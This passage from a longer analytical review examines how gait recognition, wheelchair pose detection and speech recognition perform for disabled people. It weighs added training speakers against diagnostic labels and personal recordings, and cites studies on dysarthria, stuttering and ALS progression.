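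The researchers then recorded 20 more people in two pairs of shoes. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as for the pain detector but with acceptances in place of alarms. The last column gives the scores after the researchers added 12 of the 20 people to the training data.

| Test | Original training data | With 12 more people |
|---|---|---|
| Same shoes as the stored walk | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| Different shoes | 0.471 | 0.617 |
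| Different shoes, with a stored walk for each pair | 0.868 | 0.890 |

Changing shoes nearly halved the score. Adding people to the training data recovered about a third of the loss, while having each user walk a second time, in the other shoes, recovered more than nine-tenths. The sample is small, and changing shoes is not the same as having an impairment, but the result resembles that of the Toronto pain detector, where a reference picture of the same person helped considerably.

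Somebody whose walk changes with each dose of medicine could in principle store several walks. Liberman and colleagues tried a version of this that automatically adds a new template when the walk changes while the headphones stay in the ear. Every extra template gives an impostor another pattern to match. In a trial with one user, the system accepted 94.3 per cent of genuine samples but also 7.9 per cent of impostors' samples.

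Liberman and colleagues warn that wheelchair users and people with movement differences may not benefit, because the network learned only from typical walking. They suggest that the same approach might pick up how someone uses a cane or pushes a manual wheelchair, but they did not test this. The approach would probably not help people in powered wheelchairs, because they neither step nor push the chair.

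*Recognition of Human Gait Under Asymmetric Loading* (Derlatka, 2026) studies a closer analogue to a limp. In the experiment, 215 healthy people, about 21 years old on average, walked over hidden plates that measured the force of each footstep, first normally and then carrying a 4.6-kilogram briefcase in one hand. Derlatka trained five neural networks on the normal walks alone and tested them on the walks with the briefcase.

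Individually, the five networks had identified 98.4 to 98.9 per cent of normal walks, and the briefcase reduced this by three to five percentage points. The best combination of all five fell only from 99.8 to 98.55 per cent, though that is still about seven times as many errors. The 98.55 per cent figure is also slightly too favourable, because Derlatka chose one setting using the test results. A simpler combination scored 97.94 per cent. Adding distorted copies of the normal recordings to the training data raised the best result to 98.85 per cent, without any new people or labels.

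Carrying a briefcase shifts weight between the legs, as a painful hip might, so the experiment suggests that a moderate one-sided change does not necessarily prevent recognition. It can't show much more, because a briefcase of fixed weight changes everyone's walk in roughly similar ways, whereas limps differ. The system also learned from many recordings of each person walking normally, which somebody who has always limped could not provide. The experiment didn't test whether the system could reject strangers, because everyone in the test was also in the training data.

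### Finding a body in a wheelchair

A system must detect a person before it can recognise them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. The detectors missed more people whose legs were parallel than people in mid-stride, and hidden ankles or knees reduced detection more than hidden heads or shoulders. The study did not test disabled people separately, but a wheelchair often hides the knees or ankles.

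Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *WheelPose*, tried to correct such errors with computer-generated images of people in wheelchairs. They used a game engine to make sets of 70,000 images with varied bodies, clothes, lighting and backgrounds. The upper-body movements came from recordings of real people or from software that turns written descriptions into motion. The researchers fixed the legs to the chair and added small random movements. They then fine-tuned an existing model on the images and tested it on 2,464 real pictures of wheelchair users from YouTube videos. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a model scores higher when it finds more of the people and makes fewer false detections.

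| Training data | Finding the person | Placing the body points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2 | 63.1 |
| Original model plus invented people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Original model plus invented wheelchair users | 69.5 | 67.9 |

Adding more synthetic people did not help by itself. The gain came from images that showed wheelchair users, and the model was given only the position of each person and joint, with no label for disability. This is good evidence against the claim that no amount of additional data can help. The gain was uneven, though. The share of ankles that the model placed accurately rose from about 44 to 78 per cent, but the share of hips fell from about 80 to 65 per cent, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the wheelchair hiding the hips.

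The model also fitted too closely to one kind of wheelchair user, because all the invented people had four limbs and kept their feet on the footrest. When a wheelchair user had no lower legs, the fine-tuned model predicted legs where they would usually be. It sometimes detected a person in an empty wheelchair, and a shopping trolley could cause errors. The original model had failed on people without lower limbs too, often by treating parts of the chair as their legs, so the added images replaced one error with another.

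Thirteen daily wheelchair users judged how realistic the computer-generated movements were. Although all had spinal cord injuries, they disagreed about which movements were easy, and two with injuries high on the spine found more of them difficult. Removing the tenth of the movements they rated lowest raised the body-point score from 64.8 to 65.5, while removing a random tenth raised it to 65.2. Huang and colleagues also interviewed two people with artificial legs, who wanted the skeleton to match their own bodies. One wanted each user to be able to choose whether it included the artificial limb.

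*Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) describes a way to build that difference into the labels by marking each joint as part of an intact, residual or prosthetic limb. These categories apply to joints instead of people, so they can describe a man with one prosthetic leg without naming the condition that led to the loss of his leg. The researchers also generate synthetic pictures because real ones of people with prostheses are scarce.

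For *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2026), researchers recorded prosthesis users walking on a treadmill at up to four kilometres an hour, or at the fastest speed each found comfortable. They adjusted the speed and number of repetitions to each person's stamina, and encouraged people to move in their own way if they found the standard movement difficult. Both datasets are for locating body points, and neither paper's scheme identifies the person walking.

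## Speech experiments: what added speakers fix and what remains

Researchers have far more recordings of impaired speech than pictures of disabled people's faces or videos of unusual walks, so they have tested both remedies, adding speakers and adding labels, most thoroughly on speech. Adding speakers has greatly reduced transcription errors, including for the people whose speech software transcribes least accurately, while adding labels has made little difference. Nearly all of this work measures how well software transcribes speech, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the bank's voice check would recognise the customer after her stroke.

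### A thousand hours among a hundred thousand

The best evidence for adding more data comes from Google, where Tobin and colleagues started with a speech model trained on recordings in more than 300 languages. That training data did not represent impaired speech. In the last stage of training, they added about 1,000 hours of Euphonia recordings, in which 1,246 people read phrases, to about 100,000 hours of other speech. They did not label which recordings came from Euphonia. They then tested the model on 199 other people, who read phrases that did not appear in the training data.

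The researchers also varied a weight that controls how often training draws on the new recordings. The table gives the word error rate, in per cent, for people whom speech therapists had rated as mildly, moderately or severely impaired.

| Weight of the new recordings | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not used) | 10.7 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 19.6 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 33.8 |
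| 10 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 42.6 |

At the best weight, 0.1, errors fell by about a third in every group and did not increase on typical American English. In a separate test on the unscripted conversation of 29 people with impaired speech, errors fell by 26 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Whittaker and colleagues that no amount of additional data can help, or with their prediction that more examples push unusual people further from the norm.

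But the severe group's error rate was still 4.3 times the mild group's, down only slightly from 4.5 times before the change. Speech recognition still gets nearly one word in three wrong for someone with severely impaired speech, which is too many for dictating a letter.

Using the same recordings more often did not help either. When Google gave them a weight of 10, the system made more errors on people with mild impairments than if Google had not added the recordings at all. Repeating recordings from the same 1,246 people leaves a smaller share of training for other data.

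### The two competitions

The Speech Accessibility Project's competitions let many teams work on the same recordings. In the first, in 2025, the best system got 8.11 per cent of words wrong on 50 speakers who were not in its training data, according to Zheng and colleagues. Whisper large-v2, a free OpenAI model that the organisers used unmodified, got 17.82 per cent wrong. The winners fine-tuned a public NVIDIA model on the project's recordings and averaged several of the resulting versions. The other leading teams also fine-tuned large public models. Even with access to the data, ten of the 22 teams failed to beat Whisper's word error rate.

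Word error rate is only a rough guide to whether a system is usable. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word in five. Another transcribed it as "how to spell exercise", which counts as two errors but would get the right answer from a phone. The organisers therefore also scored how much of the meaning survived. The two measures ranked the systems in nearly the same order, so the winner was not just good at getting small words right.

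The data may also help people outside the project. Rachid Riad, whose French company Callyope entered the competition, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that the recordings had improved recognition on the company's own data in several languages and conditions, though his account includes no figures.

The second competition, in 2026, used a larger collection with a better mix of conditions. The Speech Accessibility Project chose the character error rate as the main measure because it agrees better with human judgement. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a public model on about 950 hours of speech from over 1,100 people. On the first hidden test, their best entry got 7.81 per cent of characters and 11.69 per cent of words wrong, compared with 15.26 and 21.53 per cent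 for the organisers' baseline.

They also checked who benefited. They sorted 124 speakers whom their model had not heard by how many errors Whisper made on each, then compared a different model, NVIDIA's Parakeet, before and after fine-tuning. If they had sorted people by Parakeet's own errors, some would have landed in the worst group by chance, and the improvement would have looked larger than it was. The table gives character error rates, in per cent, on sentences not in the training data.

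| Whisper's error rate | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 37 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 20% |
| 5 to 15 | 38 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 27% |
| 15 to 30 | 23 | 17.0 | 10.9 | 36% |
| 30 or more | 26 | 51.9 | 30.6 | 41% |

Here the error rate fell most, even in relative terms, for the speakers who were hardest to recognize. Their error rate is still 16 times that of the easiest group, so a system's average score depends heavily on how many such speakers are in the test.

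The choice of sentences matters as well as the choice of people. Many of the project's volunteers read the same phrases. On all the recordings, most of which were of sentences also in the training data, the hardest group's error rate fell from 56 to 16 per cent, a far better result than on new sentences. For new speakers in general, the error rate was 2.58 per cent on familiar sentences and 6.42 per cent on new ones. Before fine-tuning, the model had made more errors on the familiar sentences. Part of the difference arose because the familiar sentences were often short commands, but they still had about 1.7 times fewer errors when Nguyen and colleagues compared recordings of similar length. A developer who tests on stock phrases such as "turn on the light" will therefore overestimate how well the software handles conversation.

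Systems no longer need a data centre to reach this kind of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' live entries ran on ordinary processors, with a typical total delay of about 0.9 seconds, and got about 8 per cent of characters wrong. The competition's organisers encourage this by giving prizes for speed as well as accuracy. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, selected the competition as one of 16 for 2026 (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026).

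People who rely on ordinary commercial services may not see these gains. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight services on TORGO, a widely used set of recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The best services got only 1 to 2 per cent of words wrong for the two people with mild impairments. For the four with severe impairments, every service got more than 51 per cent wrong. Some errors had causes other than poor recognition of speech sounds. GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language when the speech was unclear, and an instruction to transcribe word for word reduced its error rate on severe speech from 60.1 to 52.9 per cent. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since had several successors, which may do better.

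### Training on one severity at a time

All these gains came from adding people. Testing the narrower claim about labels requires training a system on the same people with and without the labels. Zheng, Phukon and Hasegawa-Johnson (2024) nearly did this in *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's*, using an early release of the Illinois data, which contained only people with Parkinson's.

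The researchers gave each speaker one of four severity grades, based on the percentage of characters an existing speech recogniser got wrong. Speakers with more than 40 per cent wrong received the highest grade. These grades should be more useful than a diagnosis, because they measure the errors the researchers wanted to reduce. The researchers then trained versions of the same model on different groups and tested them on 42 other people, five of whom had the highest grade. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

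| Training speech | Speakers with Parkinson's | All test speakers | Most severe test speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speech only | 0 | 36.3 | 79.7 |
| Everyone | 190 | 26.9 | 60.3 |
| Everyone except the most severe | 172 | 26.9 | 60.4 |
| Second-lowest grade only | 54 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Most severe only | 18 | 51.7 | 82.4 |
| Everyone, while also learning to estimate severity | 190 | 26.5 | 58.6 |

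A model trained only on the most severe speakers did worse on the most severe test speakers than a model trained on no impaired speech. The researchers doubt that too little data was the reason, since the 18 speakers supplied nearly 13 hours and earlier work suggests that is enough for fine-tuning. They tentatively blame the great variety among the speakers, who shared the highest grade but whom the software failed to understand for different reasons.

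In the third row, adding the 18 speakers with the most severe impairments to the other 172 made no difference for the five most severely impaired people in the test. Most of the improvement for that group came from speakers with milder impairments. Recruiting a few people with very unclear speech may therefore not make the software work for others like them.

The labels helped slightly in the last row, where the model learned to estimate each speaker's severity as well as transcribe their speech. Giving the second-lowest grade 20 per cent more weight in training produced the same overall score. These gains are about 0.4 percentage points overall. The 1.7-point improvement in the most severe group could easily be chance, because that group had only five people. The starting model mattered much more. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric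 Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned Whisper on the same collection and got 10.7 per cent of words wrong, although they tested it on a different and smaller group of speakers.

Labels that describe a real difference between voices did no better. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers also had software divide the 190 speakers into two groups by the sound of their voices, and by ear the groups were men and women. A model trained only on the men got 32.0 per cent of words wrong for men, compared with 30.1 per cent for the model trained on everyone. The model trained only on the women was also worse for women than the shared one. With only 190 speakers, the harm from training each model on less data outweighed the benefit of specialising.

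### Telling the software the diagnosis

Newer models accept written instructions along with a recording, so a therapist could describe the speaker. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* tested this with ten models on 11,218 recordings from the Illinois project. The models received the diagnosis, therapists' ratings of qualities such as breathiness, tremor and slow rate, or both.

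For nine of the ten models, the extra information made almost no difference or increased errors. One of these, which reasons in writing before it answers, got about 20 percentage points worse because its reasoning about the description displaced the transcript. The tenth model improved a lot, but only because without instructions it had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them.

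The researchers then gave two of the models the details of a different speaker with a different diagnosis. The models did about as well with the wrong details as with the right ones. Unrelated text of the same length also made the results worse, so the models were reacting to the extra text rather than to its content.

Training the models to use the clinical details helped little. Fine-tuning one model on the recordings alone cut its word error rate from 13.9 to 6.7 per cent. Fine-tuning it with clinical details as well brought the rate to 6.6 per cent, a difference well within what chance would produce. Wrong details again worked as well as right ones. A second, weaker model did about 0.4 percentage points better with the right details.

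There were two exceptions. For people with Down syndrome, the details reduced errors by a relative 7.1 per cent. That result only just reached statistical significance, and one such result is not surprising when researchers compare several groups. Using the details only for the hardest recordings also cut errors by about a tenth. But the researchers identified those recordings from errors they had already measured, whereas a phone would have to predict which recordings were hard.

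One plausible reason the labels add so little is that the software already gets the information they describe from the recording. If a woman's voice is breathy and flat, the recording captures that, and the label "Parkinson's" adds only a rough summary of voices that may not resemble hers.

### From one condition to another

Whether a developer needs speakers with every condition depends on how well a model trained on one condition recognises speech from people with another. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on people with Parkinson's. It got 39.6 per cent of words wrong for the eight TORGO speakers, compared with 10.7 per cent for new speakers with Parkinson's.

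Much of this gap probably comes from the severity of the speakers' impairments, though the model's lack of training on cerebral palsy and ALS may also contribute. Error rates for the eight people ranged from 2.1 to 76.4 per cent. The three with mild impairments averaged 8.6 per cent, better than the Parkinson's group as a whole. The other five had much less intelligible speech than most of the Illinois volunteers. Eight people are too few to separate the two causes.

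The results also don't include the same model's score on these eight people before fine-tuning, so they cannot show how much the Parkinson's recordings helped. A rough comparison with GPT-4o is not encouraging. The four people whom Alsayegh and Masood classed as severe had an average error rate of 62 per cent with the Parkinson's model, while GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, had an error rate of 60.1 per cent. The two studies used different selections of recordings, so this comparison is weak evidence.

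The results of the 2025 competition were more encouraging. People with Parkinson's supplied most of the training speech, but people with ALS gained more. The table compares the winning system's figures, given earlier, with Whisper's. Each figure is a group's average word error rate across speakers, in per cent, with the standard deviation between speakers in brackets.

| System | Parkinson's | ALS |
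|---|---|---|
| Whisper, as it came | 18.5 (19.3) | 16.3 (10.3) |
| Winning system | 9.6 (14.0) | 5.1 (3.3) |

The average for ALS fell by more than two-thirds, and so did the spread. For Parkinson's the average almost halved, but the spread fell by only about a quarter. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the people with ALS in this test varied less. On these figures, the variety among the people under a label affected how well the system served them at least as much as the amount of data did.

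In the later competition, Nguyen and colleagues' system cut the character error rate for people who had had a stroke from 20.6 to 8.6 per cent, a larger proportional drop than for any other condition, even though stroke was the smallest group in the Illinois data. The test included only four such people, and their results varied widely. Still, these results also support the idea that a model can learn from features such as slowness or blurred consonants in one condition and apply what it has learned to another.

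### Where separate categories do better

Some recent work supports the use of diagnostic labels. In *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable*, Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) studied 3,374 speakers, including healthy ones, in 12 languages. They scored how clearly a speech model separates each speaker's pronunciation of sounds that differ in one respect, such as "m" and "b", which differ in whether air escapes through the nose. The scores for several pairs of sounds make up each speaker's profile.

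Each condition had its own average profile, with nearly the same shape in every language the researchers could compare. People with Parkinson's differed clearly from people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke, which shows that a diagnosis provides information about speech. But cerebral palsy and stroke were almost impossible to tell apart, so a developer might treat them as one category, reducing the earlier count of 480 cells to 384.

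The profiles describe groups much better than individuals. When the researchers tried to identify a person's condition from their profile, they scored 22.6 on a 100-point scale, not much better than guessing among five or six groups. Two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different profiles, even though the group averages are stable.

In *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026), the same three researchers then tested whether separate models outperform a shared one. They trained software to rate speech as healthy or as mildly, moderately or severely impaired, with one version for each of three conditions and another that learned from all conditions together. On a scale to 1, the separate versions scored 0.83 against the shared version's 0.68 for cerebral palsy,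 0.72 against 0.51 for Parkinson's and 0.79 against 0.60 for ALS. They scored higher even though each had learned from only 403 to 638 people with impaired speech, while the shared version had learned from 1,831.

Zheng and colleagues found the opposite when they split speakers for transcription, probably because the tasks differ. The word "kitchen" is the same whoever says it, so a transcription system can learn it from everyone. The meaning of "moderate" varies by condition, because clinicians grade Parkinson's, ALS and cerebral palsy on different scales. A shared rater therefore has to reconcile conflicting grades, which separate raters avoid.

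The severity result also has weaknesses. Software graded 1,181 of the speakers. When the researchers compared software grades with clinicians' grades for 415 other people with Parkinson's, the two agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The researchers also tested the separate and shared versions on slightly different sets of recordings.

In *Pathology-Aware Speech Encoding and Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Baumann, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did use speakers' conditions in a transcription system. They trained part of the recogniser on 46,000 hours of speech, including impaired speech, and then continued training with a separate set of sound codes for each condition. Word errors fell by 13.2 per cent in relative terms. That figure reflects both the added speech and the separate codes, so the condition labels may account for all of the gain or very little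 of it.

### Recordings of the person themselves

A personalised model learns from one person's own recordings. Google's best known figures, 11.3 per cent for personalised models and 17.5 per cent for the shared one, are easy to misread because they come from models of very different size. Tobin and colleagues also trained a shared version of the smaller model, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives word error rates in per cent on the same 1,134 recordings.

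| Model | No impaired speech in training | Many speakers with impaired speech added | Person's own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (140 million parameters) | 38.2 | 26.4 | 11.3 |
| Larger (2 billion parameters) | 28.8 | 17.5 | not tested |

For the smaller model, adding many speakers cut the error rate by about 12 percentage points, and adding the person's own recordings cut it by another 15. Tobin and colleagues calculate that added speakers closed 64 per cent of the gap between the larger model and personalised models, but those personalised models were versions of the smaller one. A personalised version of the larger model would probably have an error rate below 11.3 per cent, so the share of the gap closed would be smaller.

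The personalised result also shows where the remaining errors come from. A small model trained on a person's own recordings recovered most of the words in severely impaired speech, so the sounds contained enough information to identify most of them. The shared model could not use that information because the way sounds map to words differs from person to person. A diagnosis does not describe this mapping, but a model can learn it from the person's own recordings.

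Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, tested whether the two approaches work better together. Using the eight TORGO speakers, they fine-tuned a small Whisper model on six people, used a seventh to choose the best version and tested it on the eighth. They also fine-tuned Whisper on one person's own recordings, and tried the first method followed by the second. On average, Whisper got 70.9 per cent of words wrong without fine-tuning, 49.3 per cent after fine-tuning on the other speakers and 36.5 per cent after fine-tuning on the person's own recordings.

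The combination also averaged 36.5 per cent, so on average it added nothing. Raja and colleagues emphasise a better figure, 32.6 per cent, but that averages each speaker's best result from several versions trained on different sets of other people. A user would not know in advance which version would work best. More usefully, the combination needed fewer recordings from the speaker. It reached 36.4 per cent with 128, while the purely personal approach needed 256 to reach 37.0 per cent. Halving the number of recordings may determine whether someone who tires after a few sentences can use the system at all.

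Personal recordings did not solve the problem for everyone. In the purely personal models, the error rate ranged from 6.6 per cent for one person to 64.3 per cent for another. The eight speakers supplied only about 132 minutes of audio in total, so more recordings might have helped. But recording is usually hardest for people with severe impairments, and a personalised model can also lose accuracy as the person's speech declines.

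A lighter method than training a separate model for each person gives the recogniser a numerical summary of the speaker's voice to use when transcribing, like the summary the bank's check uses. Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, used this method in the 2025 competition and found that it consistently beat fine-tuning without it. *When Audio-Language Models Fail* also cites another team's finding that a Google model got only about 5 per cent of words wrong on the competition's tests when given a few recordings of the same speaker with each request. Recordings of a speaker may therefore help models a good deal, even those that gained nothing from a therapist's description of the voice.

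Some people fit no category that a developer is likely to plan for. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a system for one person who has both unclear speech and a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing. Standard software could not tell when this person was speaking because it confused the weak voice with background noise. The developers trained a new detector on 1,057 one-second clips of the person's speech and silences. The system takes about 2.5 seconds to respond, which the user found acceptable because most listeners take longer to understand them.

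The most practical approach seems to be a shared model that works for most people and can be adapted to the rest. Tobin and colleagues think a shared model may already be good enough for many people with mild impairments, but that people who have severe impairments or need high accuracy at work may still be better off with a personalised one.

### Accent and language

Mankoff and colleagues mention accent as a further complication. Suppose a recogniser gets 5 per cent of words wrong for a typical speaker, 10 per cent for someone with a Nigerian accent and 20 per cent for someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke. If the extra errors simply add up, a speaker with both the accent and the slurring should expect about 25 per cent. But if the slurring removes the consonants that the software relies on to follow the accent, the rate could be 40 per cent, and a developer who tested accent and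 impairment separately would miss this.

The main public collection, from the Illinois project, is poorly suited to answering this. It contains English speech from the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, but without accent labels, outside researchers cannot pick out speakers who have both an impairment and a particular accent. A developer would have to recruit such people or ask existing volunteers for permission to use information about their accents.

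Research on other languages deals with a related problem, the shortage of recorded speakers who have an impairment and also speak a language that the software handles badly. Muller and colleagues counted 194 speakers with dysarthria in six languages, including Akan, Swahili and Tamil, that their baseline recogniser does not support. Fixing the impairment gap would help these speakers little until the software could recognise their language.

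Artificial recordings may partly substitute for real ones. Li, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inclusive ASR*, used software to make speech sound dysarthric, changing both the voice and the rhythm, and trained recognisers on the result. In Spanish, Italian and Tamil, these recognisers did significantly better than an unmodified multilingual model and than recognisers trained on speech that was only sped up or slowed down. The method needs no new volunteers with impairments for training. But, as with generated faces, the converted speech can only be as varied as the recordings the conversion software learned from.

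### Stuttering

Stuttered speech, unlike slurred speech, can have more than one correct transcript. If someone says "where did did I par par park" and the software writes "where did I park", the error rate depends on which transcript is used as the reference. If the reference includes every repetition, the software has left out three of seven words, an error rate of 43 per cent. If the reference is what the person meant to say, the error rate is zero. Someone asking a phone to find their car wants the intended sentence, while a therapist measuring the stutter needs the repetitions.

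The organisers of the Illinois competitions compare each system's output with two transcripts of each recording, one with the repetitions and false starts and one without, and count the lower error rate. This is fair to the software, but developers cannot see from the score which kind of transcript a user will get. In 2025 Whisper tended to leave repetitions out. Its output matched the clean transcript better in 11.9 per cent of the recordings and the full one better in 3.5 per cent. For the rest, the choice made no difference.

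Gohider and Basir (2025) took fourth place in that competition. Their paper, *Towards Inclusive and Fair ASR*, compares two fine-tuned models on this point. One model transcribed the question about parking as "where did did I park park", while the other reproduced every repetition. The first model also left out the second half of a long request to set a reminder. So a system that removes repetitions may also remove words the speaker meant to say.

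The project recruited the people in these examples for other conditions, such as Parkinson's. Google's collection includes people who stutter, 50 in the training set and 13 in the test set, but Tobin and colleagues report errors by severity, not by condition. A severity grade would not distinguish a man who repeats the first sound of every sentence from one whose whole speech is slurred, and a developer has to handle the two quite differently.

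### Recognising the voice instead of the words

Voice checks like the bank's need different evidence, because an impairment that makes words harder to understand could make the speaker easier to identify. A slow rate, an unusual rhythm or air escaping through the nose sets a voice apart from most others, and the software can use these features if they stay the same from call to call. The check would then work well for the bank's customer with a new voice sample recorded after her stroke, even if no software could transcribe her speech.

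The opposite could also happen, as Mankoff and colleagues feared, if people with the same impairment come to sound alike. In the 2024 study of severity grades, therapists judged that 207 of the 253 volunteers with Parkinson's had a monotonous pitch or loudness. Changes in pitch help to tell typical speakers apart, so software that relied on them would have less information to distinguish these people. It might still separate them by other features, as happened with the walks of people with Parkinson's.

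In that study, Zheng and colleagues grouped speakers by the sound of their voices, using software already trained to tell speakers apart, the same kind a bank would use. When they asked for two groups, they got men and women. This suggests that the impairment did not mask the other differences between the voices, since the groups would then more likely have been people with mild and severe impairment. It is only weak evidence, though, because most of the volunteers were easy to understand, and sorting people into two groups is far easier than telling 190 of them apart.

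A proper test would compare how often the software confuses two strangers with the same impairment and how often it confuses two strangers in general. If the supplier's impostors all had typical voices, the customer would seem very easy to identify, and the supplier would miss the risk of the software accepting another person with slurred speech in her place. The supplier would also have to count calls in which the software detected no speech. A voice as weak as that of the person with the tracheostomy might never reach the comparison, and an error rate based only on completed comparisons would leave that caller out.

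## Following the same people as their impairments change

Most of the experiments described so far recorded each person once, or over a few days or weeks. When someone enrols in a bank's voice check, the bank stores a sample of how they spoke that day, and any label attached to it, such as "mild dysarthria", describes that day too. Both can go out of date. The stroke changed the customer's voice overnight. ALS can take away a person's speech over months, Parkinson's symptoms can come and go with each dose of medicine, and some people's speech gets worse the longer they talk.

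People who share a diagnosis or a severity grade may also have different histories. A man with cerebral palsy who has had unclear speech since childhood will probably sound similar on his next call to a sample he gives today. A woman who had a stroke at 60 may have an account that still checks her speech against a sample from before the stroke, when her voice was different.

### One diagnosis, several courses

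Eshghi, Yunusova and colleagues (2022), in *Rate of speech decline in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, compared the first and last recordings of 166 people with ALS in the United States and Canada. Each person read sentences aloud, and a listener who did not know the diagnosis transcribed them. Intelligibility was the percentage of words the listener got right.

Among the 30 people who first noticed symptoms in the muscles of the head and neck, average intelligibility fell from 93 to 57 per cent in about seven months. Among the 136 who first noticed them elsewhere, it fell only from 98 to 92 per cent in about nine months. In the first group, the time from first symptoms to intelligibility below 85 per cent was 32 months. Most of the second group still had functional speech after 60 months.

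A developer would therefore learn more from a label for where the disease began than from "ALS" alone. But at the last recording, the speech of people whose disease began in the head and neck ranged from completely unintelligible to perfectly clear. Neither sex nor age of onset, which Mankoff and colleagues mention as a source of variation, significantly affected how fast speech declined in this study, so a developer who wants to predict decline in ALS may not need categories for either.

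### Google's four speakers

*An Analysis of Degenerating Speech Due to Progressive Dysarthria on ASR Performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) examines how such a decline affects speech recognition. The researchers searched Google's Euphonia collection for people whose speech had got worse while they were contributing, and chose four people with ALS. Speech therapists graded the severity of each person's speech impairment month by month, and the researchers sorted the recordings by grade. The table shows when the recordings in each grade were made, in days since the person's first recording. "Anarthric" means unable to form words.

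| Speaker | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Profound | Anarthric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–55 | 83–89 | 191–216 | 324–421 | – |
| 2 | – | 0–14 | 17–56 | 42–132 | 133–194 |
| 3 | 0–29 | 191–292 | 314 | – | – |
| 4 | 0–50 | 55–79 | 214–220 | – | – |

A dataset that listed Speaker 1 as "mild" would have been wrong within three months. Tomanek and colleagues avoided this by grading recordings instead of people, and other dataset makers could do the same.

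The study compared three models on phrases of three to five words. The first was trained only on typical speech, about 162,000 hours of it. The second was the same model after fine-tuning on about 1,200 other people with impaired speech, a fifth of whom had ALS. The third was a personalised model, fine-tuned on the speaker's own earliest recordings. All three made more errors as speech got worse. The personalised model usually did best, but for Speaker 2 it did almost as badly as the first model and slightly worse than the second, which had not been trained on Speaker 2's recordings.

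Tomanek and colleagues then tested what would help at the last and hardest stage, using Speakers 1 and 2, the only ones with enough recordings. They fixed the number of recordings at 400 for Speaker 1 and 100 for Speaker 2, and compared ways of choosing them. The baseline took them all from the earliest stage. The table shows how many percentage points each alternative cut from the baseline's word error rate, as 95 per cent confidence intervals.

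| Recordings used for training | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late ones only, half the budget | 7 to 25 | 9 to 13 |
| Half early, half late | 14 to 32 | 10 to 15 |
| Late ones only, whole budget | 20 to 39 | 16 to 20 |

Recent recordings improved recognition much more than old ones. Tomanek and colleagues conclude that people need not make many early recordings if their only purpose is to improve later recognition. For Speaker 1, however, adding the early half of the recordings to the late half cut the error rate by a further 1 to 13 points. The paper's text attributes this benefit to Speaker 2 instead, but its figures show no clear gain for that speaker.

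Even the best models had high error rates at the last stage. The researchers studied very few people, and chose them because their speech had declined and an ordinary recogniser's performance had dropped by at least 10 per cent. The study therefore cannot show how often or how fast recognition becomes less accurate for people with ALS. The confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about which phrases were in the test, so they give little indication of how well the models would work for a fifth speaker. Tomanek and colleagues planned a larger study that would include other conditions, but it does not seem to have appeared.

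The recordings for such a study may already exist. *Automatic Prediction of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Progression using Longitudinal Speech Transformer* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) used repeated recordings of people with ALS to predict how the disease would progress. *Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics* describes several large studies that aimed to monitor the disease by having people with ALS read sentences into a phone or tablet, some of them every day. If the participants' consent allowed it, researchers could run a speech recogniser on such recordings and repeat Google's test on many more people.

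### Systems built for one speaker

Some people now use apps that could keep a personal model up to date. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) describes a German speaker whose speech was impaired by a viral brain disease. The speaker read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours, with long breaks because recording took so much effort. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper on these recordings and put the result in a phone app. The speaker can correct the app's mistakes, and the server stores each correction with the audio. Everyday use added 8.8 hours of speech this way. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

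| Speech used for fine-tuning | Fairy tales | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4 | 109.7 |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8 | 38.0 |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| All the fairy tales | not reported | 7.8 |
| All the fairy tales and the corrections | 9.7 | not tested |

An hour and a half of reading removed most of the app's errors on fairy tales, but the app still got more than a third of the words in everyday speech wrong. The speaker had to read for many more hours before it became reliable in daily life.

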